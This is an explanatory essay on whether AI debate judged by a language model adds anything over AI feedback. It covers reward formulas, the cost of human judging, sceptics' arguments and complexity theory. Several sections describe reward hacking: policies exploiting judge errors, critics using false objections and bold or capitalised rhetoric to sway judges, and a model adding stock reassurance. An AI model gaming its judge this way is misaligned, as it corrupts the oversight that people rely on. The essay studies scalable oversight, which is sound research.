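# Whether debate judged by a language model adds anything over AI feedback

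## How AI feedback and debate each produce a training reward

Debate is a proposed method of training AI systems on questions whose answers people find hard to check. Two models argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner, and the verdict determines each model's training reward. The original proposal, from 2018, assumed a human judge. Recent training experiments use a language model instead, because training requires far more verdicts than people can supply, and much faster. Debate with a model as judge resembles a simpler method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model grades answers without hearing arguments about them. Sceptics suspect that the arguing uses extra computation for little benefit. Whether they are right depends mainly on what the judge reads and what each model is rewarded for.

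### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. A training program picks a question, and the model in training, known as the *policy*, writes one answer or, more often, several. Each answer gets a score. The program then adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Over many rounds, the policy learns to write answers that score higher, whether or not they are what the designers wanted.

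If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a checker can compare the policy's final answer with it and return a score of 1 or 0. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the stored answers are the *ground truth*. Such problems don't require a judge, but experiments on judges use them because the experimenters can keep the answers out of the training and use them afterwards to count the judge's mistakes. In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) also train one policy on the true answers, as an approximate upper bound on what any judge could achieve.

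Most work can't be scored against a set of correct answers. Tests can show that a program gives the right outputs, but they can't show that anyone will be able to maintain it. The established way to score such work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers and mark the better one. They can't judge answers fast enough to keep up with training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model* or *preference model*, to predict their choices, and the policy then learns from that model's scores. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, put the usual requirement at tens of thousands of human comparisons. They also point out that the reward in RLHF already comes from a model during training, with human judgments entering through the data used to train that model.

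### Two kinds of AI feedback

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, originated RLAIF by replacing part of that data with a model's judgments. They wanted an assistant that would turn down harmful requests and explain why, without paying anyone to label harmful answers. Their model wrote two responses to a provocative prompt. They then gave a separate *feedback model* the conversation, both responses and one written principle, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful response, along with a multiple-choice question about which response was better. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. The team wrote sixteen principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They then followed ordinary RLHF, training a preference model on the labels and a policy against the preference model.

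People still wrote the principles and supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, which the team mixed with 182,831 machine-made comparisons about harmlessness. Constitutional AI also has an earlier stage in which the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. This stage can resemble debate, but no judge rules on the critiques and no model earns a reward for writing a good one. The critiques only help to produce better text for the model to imitate.

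*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes how RLAIF replaces RLHF's probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that a model does. No later step corrects for this substitution, so a bias in the model's preferences passes into the reward and then into the policy.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) distinguished two forms of the method. In the form they call canonical, a general-purpose language model compares pairs of answers. It compares each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. The averaged preferences train a reward model, which then trains the policy. The reward model goes stale as training proceeds, because it learned from answers the policy wrote at the start and the policy's new answers are less and less like those.

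Lee and colleagues' other form, direct RLAIF, drops the reward model. Instead, the language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the model splits its probability equally between 7 and 9, for example, the average is 8 before rescaling. Lee and colleagues found that human raters liked the results of AI feedback about as much as those of human feedback. The researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

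The relevant comparison for debate is *direct grading*, a form of AI feedback in which the judge sees only the question and the answer, and its verdict is the reward. Kenton and colleagues use this as their baseline. They ask a fixed judge model eight times whether an answer is correct, and the policy's reward is the share of favourable votes.

### Debate as a training game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for training agents on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents receive the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training pushes each agent to win as often as it can, and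 the game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the simplest version, the two agents are copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as Go programs do.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first agent, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped listening there would pick Bali. Alice then says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement changes the verdict a sensible judge would give, but the judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, not weigh everything that could be said about either place. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, but they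 treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

The debate serves to produce a reward for training. Irving and colleagues say that once training is over, the agents can stop after stating their answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the DeepMind team also keeps only the answering model's first response. They would therefore count the protocol as working even if the opponent exaggerated or lied, provided that the first response was correct and aligned.

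In Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper, the judge was a person, but they did not expect a person to read every debate. Where human time was limited, they suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and having it judge most debates. They thought this model could be weaker than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, and people could check it by judging some of the same debates. Experiments now commonly go further by having an off-the-shelf language model judge every debate, and that model need not have seen a human verdict on any debate.

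### Debates without a judge

"Debate" has a second meaning in the research literature, and the two get mixed up. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Most of their experiments used three copies and two rounds, and the copies usually settled on a common answer. This kind of debate has no winner and doesn't change the models' weights. It is a way to get a better answer at run time, and the natural alternative is a majority vote among copies that answer independently. Some related methods also end with a vote.

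Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, call this the deliberative sense of debate and contrast it with the adversarial sense, in which a judge arbitrates. Their own system is deliberative even though it involves training. Each of its "critics" reads the first-round answers and writes a new answer, without having to persuade anyone. A critic's reward depends on the ground truth, with a small bonus for brevity, and the training compares the critic's correctness with the average of the first-round models.

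Results for run-time debate may not carry over to debate used for training, or vice versa. Kenton and colleagues mention earlier work in which run-time debate produced no better reasoning than a majority vote over the same number of responses. That result counts against using debate to get better answers from a fixed model, but it has little bearing on whether an opponent makes a judge's verdicts better to train on.

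Some experiments have a judge and opposing debaters but don't train a model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) show debates to a fixed judge and measure how well its verdicts match the ground truth. The reward would be this accurate at the start of training, before any policy could learn the judge's weaknesses.

### The schemes in one notation

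Write q for the question and a for the answer. Let J be the judge's score, a number from 0 to 1 that stands for its confidence that the answer is correct or for the share of its votes in favour. Under direct grading the policy's reward is

r = J(q, a)

and training moves the policy toward whichever answer gets the highest J.

Recent training experiments mostly use a lopsided version of the 2018 game, *proposer-critic debate*. One debater, the *proposer*, gives the answer. The other, the *critic*, offers no answer of its own and examines the proposer's. If c is the critique, the rewards are

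proposer: r = J(q, a, c)  
critic: 1 − r

If six of the judge's eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is strictly constant-sum rather than zero-sum, but Kenton and colleagues note that this difference does not affect the equilibria.

The critic gains by pushing J down. Arcadia Alignment, a research group whose notation this adapts, spells out what follows for the proposer in the ideal case where both sides play perfectly. The best answer is the one that survives the strongest critique:

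a* = the answer a that maximises [ the minimum over c of J(q, a, c) ]

Adding a critic can change what the policy learns. In an example with invented numbers, a judge that sees each answer alone gives 0.9 to a fluent but wrong answer and 0.7 to a correct but clumsy one, so direct grading reinforces the wrong answer. In debate, the critic finds the error in the fluent answer and lowers its score to 0.3. Its strongest critique of the correct answer lowers that score only to 0.6, so the correct answer is now reinforced. Actual training only approximates this, because the proposer faces the critiques that the current critic happens to write, not the most damaging ones possible.

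In the DeepMind experiments, a single model acts as both proposer and critic, under different prompts. For each question, the program picks one turn at random, such as the critique. It generates the earlier turns once, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and continues the debate from each version until the judge gives a verdict. The policy learns from the differences in reward between those versions. Roughly half of the training therefore goes into critiques, which nobody will use after deployment. It takes less compute to use a prompted model with fixed weights as the critic. The critic and judge then act together as a single, more elaborate grader, whereas a trained critic can adapt as the proposer changes.

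Between direct grading and a full debate there are intermediate steps, and Elasky and colleagues treat the whole series as a ladder of graders in the style of RLAIF. With d for a defence by the proposer and b for a rebuttal, it looks like this:

| Scheme | What the judge reads | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | question, answer | J(q, a) | no critic |
| Consultancy | question, answer, the proposer's defence of it | J(q, a, d) | no critic |
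| One critique | question, answer, critique | J(q, a, c) | 1 − J(q, a, c) |
| Debate with rebuttal | question, answer, critique, the proposer's reply | J(q, a, c, b) | 1 − J(q, a, c, b) |

A debate gives the judge more to read than a bare answer does, and the extra text might help or mislead the judge regardless of who wrote it. *Consultancy* controls for this by having the proposer argue at length with no reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) distinguishes a consultant from a debater by the fact that a consultant never sees an opponent's arguments. If debate beats direct grading but not consultancy, the opponent has contributed little.

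Comparisons between experiments also depend on who chooses the answer that the model defends. In some studies the researchers assign the consultant a position, which may be false. Elasky and colleagues object that this makes consultancy look worse than it is, because the model has to defend an answer it would not have given. They use *open* consultancy, where the model argues for its own answer, and their critic is free to agree with the proposer. The DeepMind critic may also agree, and one of its prompts includes an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but its reward is still 1 − r, which is highest when the judge rejects the answer.

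The setups also differ in what the judge can see. In a *hidden-information setting*, the debaters can read a source text, such as a short story, that the judge cannot. A debater can help simply by quoting the right passage. In the ladder above, the judge sees the whole problem, as it would when grading a proof or a program, so the critic can only contribute something the judge could in principle have worked out alone.

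### Reward hacking

All these rewards are the judge's opinion, so a policy can get a higher reward by exploiting the judge's errors without doing the task any better. This is called *reward hacking*. In a mild case, Bai and colleagues trained too long against their preference model, and the assistant began adding stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Presumably the preference model scored warm language highly, and the policy learned to add it whether or not it suited the question.

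Debate adds a critic that can point out the policy's errors, but this also creates another way to fool the judge. The critic can win with a false objection if the judge believes it. This *judge hacking by the critic* leads the judge to reject correct answers. In the invented example, a critic that learned to raise alarming but false objections might lower the correct answer's score from 0.6 to 0.2, below the wrong answer's 0.3, and training would again reinforce the wrong answer.

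## The case that a model judge turns debate into AI feedback

Sceptics argue that debate is either impractical or redundant, depending on who judges it. If people judge the debates, training needs far more verdicts than they can supply. If a language model does, the reward is a model's opinion, which direct grading provides with fewer model calls. The claim about human judges can be checked largely by arithmetic. The claim about model judges is harder to assess, because people can mean several things when they say that debate "collapses" into AI feedback.

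### What human judging would cost

If a training run had 1,000 steps with 512 debates per step, and a person needed ten minutes to judge each debate, judging them all would take about 85,000 hours, or about 43 working years at 2,000 hours a year.

Ten minutes is a realistic figure. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 51 people judged 448 debates and spent about 11 minutes on each. The judging took roughly 82 hours in total, slightly less than a single step of the imagined run. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used more than a thousand hours of human judging. The team hired 30 people at $35 an hour, trained them for a week, tested them for another week and kept 21. Because people remember what they have read, each judge could see only one question about any story, and the team had only 200 usable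 questions for its human experiments. It could reuse the same questions with model judges as often as it wanted.

Collecting debates takes even longer when people also write the arguments. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) took from February to August 2023 to collect debates from 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on a university debate team.

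These studies all used short texts. Kenton and colleagues point out that an AI agent's single attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. They call fast human judgment of such attempts "hopelessly impractical". By a common rule of thumb, a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

At the wage that Khan and colleagues paid, the cost of the imagined run depends heavily on what each verdict involves:

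| What people do for each debate | Hours | Working years | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person gives a ten-minute verdict | 85,000 | 43 | $3 million |
| Eight people each give a ten-minute verdict, matching the eight votes DeepMind takes from its judge model | 683,000 | 341 | $24 million |
| One person reads a million-token attempt in full | 25.6 million | 12,800 | $896 million |

A large AI company could afford $3 million, but speed would still be a problem because the training program normally waits for the verdicts on one step before it starts the next. The judging alone would take about a week with 512 judges on call day and night, or a year with 43 people working office hours. Human judging of short debates is therefore expensive and awkward, but the sceptic overstates the case by calling it impossible.

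Debate also partly addresses the problem of length. Irving and colleagues expected that some questions and answers would be too large to show to a person, and they proposed that the debaters reveal only the parts in dispute. In a debate about a hundred-page report, the judge might read one paragraph and two claims about it. If this works for agents' attempts too, nobody has to read a million tokens, and the time per verdict falls back towards ten minutes. That would be an advantage over having people grade long attempts directly, but the verdicts would still take 85,000 hours.

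### A judge trained on human verdicts

The dilemma leaves out an option that was in the original proposal, a judge model trained on human verdicts. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) describes a similar but broader plan, with debate as one example: ask people what they want, train models on their answers, and optimise AI systems against those models. Training against a model of human judgement was therefore part of the plan almost from the start.

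Training the judge on human verdicts is affordable. Ordinary RLHF uses tens of thousands of human comparisons. Having people judge 30,000 debates at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours and cost about $175,000 in wages. The judge would be trained to predict what a person would decide, so the scheme would be closer to RLHF than to AI feedback.

A sceptic could reply that the predictor learns from debates that people have already judged, but the debaters keep changing during training, and they get more reward by finding arguments that the predictor misjudges. People would have to continue judging new debates to keep it accurate. How many they would need to judge is an empirical question. Irving and colleagues hoped the number would be modest, because a predictor that only has to judge could learn from less data than the debaters need.

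Most recent experiments use off-the-shelf models as judges, a practice that began mainly for researchers' convenience. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier DeepMind paper, describes its models as "stand-ins for human judges". In an online discussion of the paper, a team member explained that model judges let the researchers work faster, but that they still imagined people judging when a developer aligned a model in practice. They said they would want much more validation before using model judges for that.

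By August 2026 the plan had changed. Kenton and colleagues expect current AI systems to supply the rewards for training the next generation, while people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. Audits can take fairly little time, since checking one debate in a hundred from the imagined run would take about 850 hours. But an audit only measures how often the judge is wrong. The model still sets the reward in the other 99 debates, so the sceptic's objection now applies to the intended method as well as to the experiments.

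### What follows if a model judges

Stated carefully, the argument about model judges has three steps:

- The reward comes from a language model with fixed weights and a prompt. A critic can affect it only by changing the text that this model reads.
- Training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge model scores highly.
- Training on a language model's judgments is what AI feedback means. Debate with a model judge is therefore a kind of AI feedback.

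The sceptic is right that debate judged by a model is a form of AI feedback. Kenton and colleagues present debate as a way to reduce reward hacking in RLAIF, not as an alternative to RLAIF. But the sceptic also wants to conclude that debate has no advantage over direct grading that would justify the extra expense. That doesn't follow, because one form of AI feedback can be much better than another.

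No researcher seems to have published the whole dilemma under their own name, but parts of it appear in forum comments. In a discussion of "amplified oversight", a family of methods that includes debate, one commenter said it all looked like "RLHF with extra steps". Their main complaint was a different one, that RLHF doesn't work in the first place. But they also thought it was a wild assumption that an AI judge, unlike a human one, would aim to find the truth.

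A sceptic who argues that debate adds nothing because a model judge makes it a form of AI feedback has to say what relevant feature it shares with direct grading. The two might share a source of values, a body of knowledge or an incentive, and different evidence bears on each possibility.

### The same source of values

A judge model's training and prompt determine what it counts as a good answer. A critic can point out new facts, but the judge decides whether they matter. Suppose a company wants short, maintainable programs, but its judge model favours long ones with many comments. A critic can win by showing that a comment is false, but it will usually lose if it objects to the length, and after enough losses training will teach it to stop raising it. Debate and direct grading would then both push the policy towards long programs.

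This matters because safety arguments for debate have relied on people to supply the standards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists "good human input" among the requirements for solving outer alignment, the problem of rewarding the behaviour people want. Developers who replace the human judge have to get that input another way. Kenton and colleagues would get it from the people who write the rules and carry out the audits. Bai and colleagues did something similar in Constitutional AI, where people wrote the principles and a model applied them.

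The forum commenter raised a related worry about using each generation of models to judge the next. The commenter argued that the new model would at best be as well aligned as the old one, and probably less so. A defender of the approach replied that the new model could turn out better or worse aligned. A more capable model may be better at finding situations in which it would misbehave, and developers could then train its successor on those situations. That reply is reasonable, but somebody still has to recognise the misbehaviour, and a judge with the wrong standards may not.

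The sceptic is therefore largely right about values. The main qualification is that judges don't always apply their own standards consistently. For example, a judge model whose standards include patient safety might approve a treatment plan until a critic points out a dangerous interaction between two drugs. The criticism brings the verdict closer to what the judge's existing values imply.

To test this kind of collapse, researchers would need cases in which informed people and the unaided judge agree on the facts but disagree about what matters. If debate brings the judge's verdicts no closer to the people's than direct grading does, the collapse is real. If debate reliably brings them closer, the sceptic is wrong even about values. Competition mathematics can't provide the test, because everyone agrees on what makes a final answer correct.

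### The same knowledge

The models in a debate are often closely related. In the DeepMind experiments, the proposer and critic share the same weights, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is a smaller model from the same family. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that judge and policy have similar architectures and training data, and that people overseeing a superhuman system would differ from it much more. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also paired debaters with judges from the same family. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro.

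Related models may share blind spots, which would make the critic less useful. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge alone accepts 20% of wrong answers, the critic misses the error in 20% of them, and the judge accepts every valid objection. If the two models' mistakes are independent, only 4% of wrong answers get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% still get through, the same as without the critic. Related models presumably fall somewhere in between, with less benefit the more their mistakes overlap.

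Two related models may still detect different flaws. The critic may be the more capable of the two, as it was in the pairings that Elasky and colleagues chose. It can also focus entirely on looking for a flaw. A model that misses a mistake when asked for a general verdict may find it when asked to attack the answer, much as a person catches more spelling errors when looking only for those.

Research on ordinary AI feedback offers a partial parallel. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues studied a common recipe in which a model first imitates answers written by GPT-3.5 and then trains on GPT-4's preferences. The preference stage could raise the model's win rate against a reference model by more than ten percentage points. But when GPT-4 also wrote the answers, imitation alone did as well as the original recipe or better,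 and adding the preference stage made little difference. Most of the apparent benefit of feedback had come from GPT-4 being a stronger model than GPT-3.5.

This experiment did not test debate, and its trained models learned from stronger ones, whereas debate is meant for policies more capable than their judges. Still, it suggests asking what information a source of feedback adds to the rest of the training setup. If the critic has no useful information that the judge would have missed, then debate adds no knowledge beyond AI feedback for that pair of models.

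Elasky and colleagues propose an audit to find this out. Researchers take a small set of answers from the intended task, each already known to be right or wrong, and ask the critic which are correct. They then compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's accuracy without a critique. They also read some debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims or merely summarises them, because the critic's knowledge helps only if the judge uses it. A further test would be to swap in an unrelated critic of equal accuracy. If the judge's verdicts improved, shared blind spots would be a likely reason.

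Hidden-information experiments can't settle this question. Khan and colleagues' debaters knew things that the judges didn't, but only because the experimenters kept the judges from reading the stories, which had a median length of about 7,000 tokens.

### The same incentive

Under both direct grading and debate, the policy earns its reward by getting the judge to approve its answer, though in debate the judge hears an objection first. Either way, the policy has a reason to be convincing, whether or not it is right. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a 2026 post about debate training, concedes that "by definition, such training encourages AIs to persuade the Judge".

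Supporters of debate accept much of this. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. They think a debate opponent can prevent it. The sceptic answers that the opponent gets its reward from the same flawed judge. Training then pushes both models to exploit the judge's weaknesses, one to get bad answers accepted and the other to get good answers rejected, and there is no general reason for these errors to cancel out.

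But human judges create the same incentive problem. Michael and colleagues point out that if people can't tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. They designed their consultancy baseline, in which the assigned answer is wrong half the time, as a worst case of this. If a shared incentive to please the judge were enough to make debate worthless, debate before human judges would be worthless too, so the sceptic can't blame the switch to a model judge.

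Replacing human judges with a model lets the policy explore the judge's weaknesses more thoroughly. In the imagined training run, eight votes on each of 512,000 debates would come to about four million verdicts from the same frozen model. That model would judge the tenth attempt at a trick exactly as it judged the first, whereas a person might have grown suspicious by then and mentioned it to colleagues.

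Only a training experiment can test this version of the collapse, because untrained debaters have not yet learned to exploit the judge. Researchers would train one policy by direct grading and another by debate, using the same frozen judge, and compare their rewards with the ground truth. If rewards rise while correctness falls equally in both, the opponent has not changed the incentive in any way that matters. If correctness holds up under debate but not under direct grading, the opponent has changed the incentive. Kenton and colleagues ran such a comparison on mathematics problems and found less reward hacking with debate.

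### The critic as part of the grader

A more modest version of the sceptical view doesn't depend on shared blind spots or bad incentives. Language models often do better when they write out their working, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A judge that reasons this way may already look for objections to the answer it is judging. On this view, a critique is just more working from a separate call to a model.

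For a critic with fixed weights, this can be made exact. Let C(q, a) be the critique that the critic writes of answer a to question q, and define a new grader G:

G(q, a) = J(q, a, C(q, a))

G takes a question and an answer and returns a score, just as a direct grader does. If the critic sometimes writes different critiques of the same answer, G returns the answer's average score across them. The proposer's reward is the same whether G is two models or one model that critiques the answer privately.

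A commenter who had worked on adversarial debate raised this objection in the discussion of the post by Elasky and colleagues. In the post, the critic reasons about whether the answer is correct, then chooses to agree or disagree with the proposer, and both debaters can see why it chose that side. The commenter said that this didn't sound like debate and that "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader". A scaffold here is a program that calls a model several times and combines the results. The commenter thought that research on overseeing stronger models should test debaters who are really opposed, and that anything else was only playing around with scaffolding.

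The authors conceded that their form of debate was not adversarial, and said they had chosen it partly to make a fair comparison with open consultancy. They described a reward rule that might turn it into a game. The debaters would win or lose reward when they disagreed, get nothing when they agreed on a right answer, and both lose reward when they agreed on a wrong one. In training without ground truth, the judge would presumably also have to decide when both were wrong.

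The concession covers one protocol. The commenter didn't claim that all debate before a model judge reduces to grading, and asked for adversarial tests because they might show otherwise. The DeepMind critic, for instance, gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the answer, and it trains alongside the proposer. With such a critic, G changes from step to step as the critic learns what works against the proposer's latest answers.

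Someone who holds the deflationary view can accept this and call the result a grader that updates during training. The two sides would then disagree about little more than the name. A grader that adapts as the policy learns to exploit its errors would still be a real improvement on a frozen one.

A fair experiment would have a lone judge write its own critique of the answer before ruling, using as much computation as the separate critic had used. If its verdicts were as good as those of a judge with a critic, and held up as well in training, the separate critic would be unnecessary. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, while the judge in their direct-grading baseline wrote about 3,000 words per verdict early in training. But the critic could reason privately at any length before writing, so the length of a critique is a poor guide to the computation behind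 it.

For fixed models, Elasky and colleagues lean towards the simpler description. They suggest that it may often be cheaper to ask an independent critic to check the answer once, and then to show the judge both the answer and the critique. They leave open whether longer exchanges would help more in training.

### One judge can give two different rewards

The immediate reply to the collapse argument is that two reward functions can differ even if they use the same judge. Direct grading rewards the policy with J(q, a), the judge's score for answer a to question q. Debate with one critique c rewards it with J(q, a, c), and the critique can change the judge's score for the same answer.

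Debate trains the policy differently from direct grading only if critiques lower some answers' scores more than others. The policy learns from differences between the scores of competing answers, so a critic that lowered every score by 0.1 would not change what it learns. In the earlier invented example, critiques lowered the fluent wrong answer's score more than the correct answer's, so the correct answer came out ahead. If the critic were better at discrediting correct answers than wrong ones, the same judge would give a worse reward than it gives under direct grading.

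## The case that an opponent adds something a single grader lacks

Defenders of debate expect critiques to lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of correct ones, because a critic can point to a real flaw in a wrong answer but has to invent one in a correct answer. A judge can often confirm a real flaw that it would have missed on its own.

### What the critic does for the judge

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, so the author traces the function on that input, step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version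 from the one documented. The judge now only has to look up a version number, whereas a direct grader would have had to notice, in the whole change, that the version mattered.

Elasky and colleagues describe the hope for debate as letting judges "falsify local claims as a proxy for global claims". The critic does the harder part, which is searching for the flaw, and the judge checks what the critic found. A weak judge therefore gets some use out of a stronger model's ability without having to trust that model.

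A judge with unlimited knowledge and computation would gain nothing from a critic. It could work through every possible objection to an answer, and every reply, before giving its first verdict, so J(q, a, c) would equal J(q, a) for every critique c. The benefit therefore depends on the critic having information that the judge lacks or having done computation that the judge hasn't. Elasky and colleagues tested fixed judges and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

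The critic can also improve during training. Suppose the policy learns to cite theorems that don't apply, because the judge gives high scores to any answer that names one. A frozen direct grader will keep rewarding this trick. In debate, a critic that checks the theorem and points out the misuse will start to win, and training will reinforce checking. If the policy moves on to subtler misuses, the critic earns reward for catching those too. Irving and colleagues call this a natural curriculum, because each debater faces an opponent of roughly its own strength. But the critic can only expose tricks that the judge recognises once the critic points them out.

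### How much a critique has to change

Suppose the policy might give either of two answers to a question, one correct and the other wrong but polished. The probabilities that the judge accepts them, which are invented, look like this:

| What the judge reads | Correct answer | Polished wrong answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.70 | 0.80 | the wrong answer |
| The answer and the best factual critique | 0.60 | 0.25 | the correct answer |
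| The answer and the best critique of any kind, rhetoric included | 0.20 | 0.25 | the wrong answer |

With factual critiques, the critic exposes a real error in the polished but wrong answer and can only complain about the presentation of the correct one. If the critic also learns rhetoric that takes 0.50 off any answer's score, it will use that rhetoric against the correct answer. Against the wrong answer it will keep pointing out the real error, because that lowers the score to 0.25 and the rhetoric would lower it only to 0.30.

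Debate favours the correct answer only if that answer scores higher after both answers have faced their most damaging critiques. The wrong answer starts 0.10 ahead, so critiques have to lower its score by over 0.10 more than they lower the correct answer's. Factual critiques lower the wrong answer's score by 0.55 and the correct answer's by 0.10, which is easily enough. When the critic can also use rhetoric, the reductions are 0.55 and 0.50. The wrong answer still loses more, but only by 0.05, so training favours it.

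The critic doesn't have to find the error every time. Suppose when it misses, it complains about the presentation and the wrong answer's score falls only to 0.70. The wrong answer will then average less than the correct answer's 0.60 if the critic finds the error in more than about 22% of debates. With the rhetoric, no success rate is high enough. At least with these numbers, the judge's resistance to bad objections matters more than the critic's skill at finding errors. The danger is real, since Kenton and colleagues saw critics resort to bold type and capital letters during training.

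Critics may help judges by making them stricter. Elasky and colleagues found that accepting a wrong answer accounted for at least 70% of their judges' mistakes in 14 of 20 combinations of models and protocol. Judges like these are too generous, so an opponent who makes them stricter could correct many of their errors. A judge that already rejected too many correct answers would need different help, such as a reply from the proposer to the critique.

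### What the complexity theorem proves

Each extra turn in a debate lets a side answer what the other has just said. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, to work out what these turns add. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They allowed the debaters unlimited computation and assumed that both play perfectly. The questions that H can settle then depend on who speaks before it rules:

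| Who speaks | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H accepts the question | P |
| One advocate, unopposed | some statement x makes H accept | NP |
| An advocate, then a critic | some x makes H accept whatever reply y the critic gives | one level above NP |
| Both sides in turn, with more turns for longer questions | the advocate can always find a statement that keeps it winning | PSPACE |

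*NP* contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, even if finding the proof is very hard. With a large Sudoku, for example, an unopposed advocate can fill in the grid, and the judge only has to check the rows, columns and boxes. *PSPACE* contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of these problems have no known short proof. To prove that a player can win from a given position in a long board game, for example, an advocate may have to show a good answer to every possible move by the opponent. Researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

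One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, of which 95 are no greater than 500. Suppose the proposer claims that there are 170. It must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 170, so at least one is false. If it gives 95 and 75, the critic picks the upper half, where the true count is 73. The proposer then splits that half, and so on. After about ten splits the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to do that check and some addition. For numbers up to 2 to the power of 100, about 100 splits are enough, although nobody could test all those numbers.

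The theorem's judge is an algorithm, so someone who accepts the theorem as support for debate can't object merely because a machine gives the verdicts. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular language model is a good enough judge, only that for each problem in PSPACE we can choose a judge for which perfect play gives the right answer. In the prime-counting debate, that judge has to add correctly and recognise a prime every time. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies, and suggest that there is some threshold of judging ability above which debate is limited mainly by the debaters. Only experiments can show whether a person or a model is above it.

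Their one experiment used a machine as the judge. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels to the classifier. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels from the debate. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates the lying debater had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that rule, accuracy with six pixels was 74.4%. The experiment shows that competing debaters can inform a mechanical judge when they see information it lacks and cannot lie about the evidence. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the competition, because it compared the debaters' pixels with random ones, not with pixels chosen by a lone advocate.

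### What a single prover can do under questioning

The comparison with NP somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the single advocate in NP makes one statement and faces no questions. In an *interactive proof*, a judge with little computing power asks one powerful, untrusted prover randomly chosen questions. A 1992 theorem established that this arrangement also reaches PSPACE. So a judge that asks the right questions can do without an opponent on problems with a complete mathematical definition.

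Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* why this doesn't settle the matter. Training a model to follow human intent depends on human judgments, which are a *black box*, meaning researchers can ask a person for a verdict but can't write down the rule that produces it. The 1992 theorem fails for computations that use a black box, but the result for debate still holds. In this setting, competition therefore adds something that questioning alone can't provide.

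This argument is weaker when a language model is the judge. Developers know the model's weights, so they can write down in full the computation that produces its verdicts. In principle, a lone prover could then prove what the model would conclude after a very long deliberation. Proofs about computations of this size would take a great deal of computing power and, like debate, would not show whether the model's conclusion was right. Still, a sceptic can fairly say that one of the best theoretical reasons for having an opponent applies mainly to human judges.

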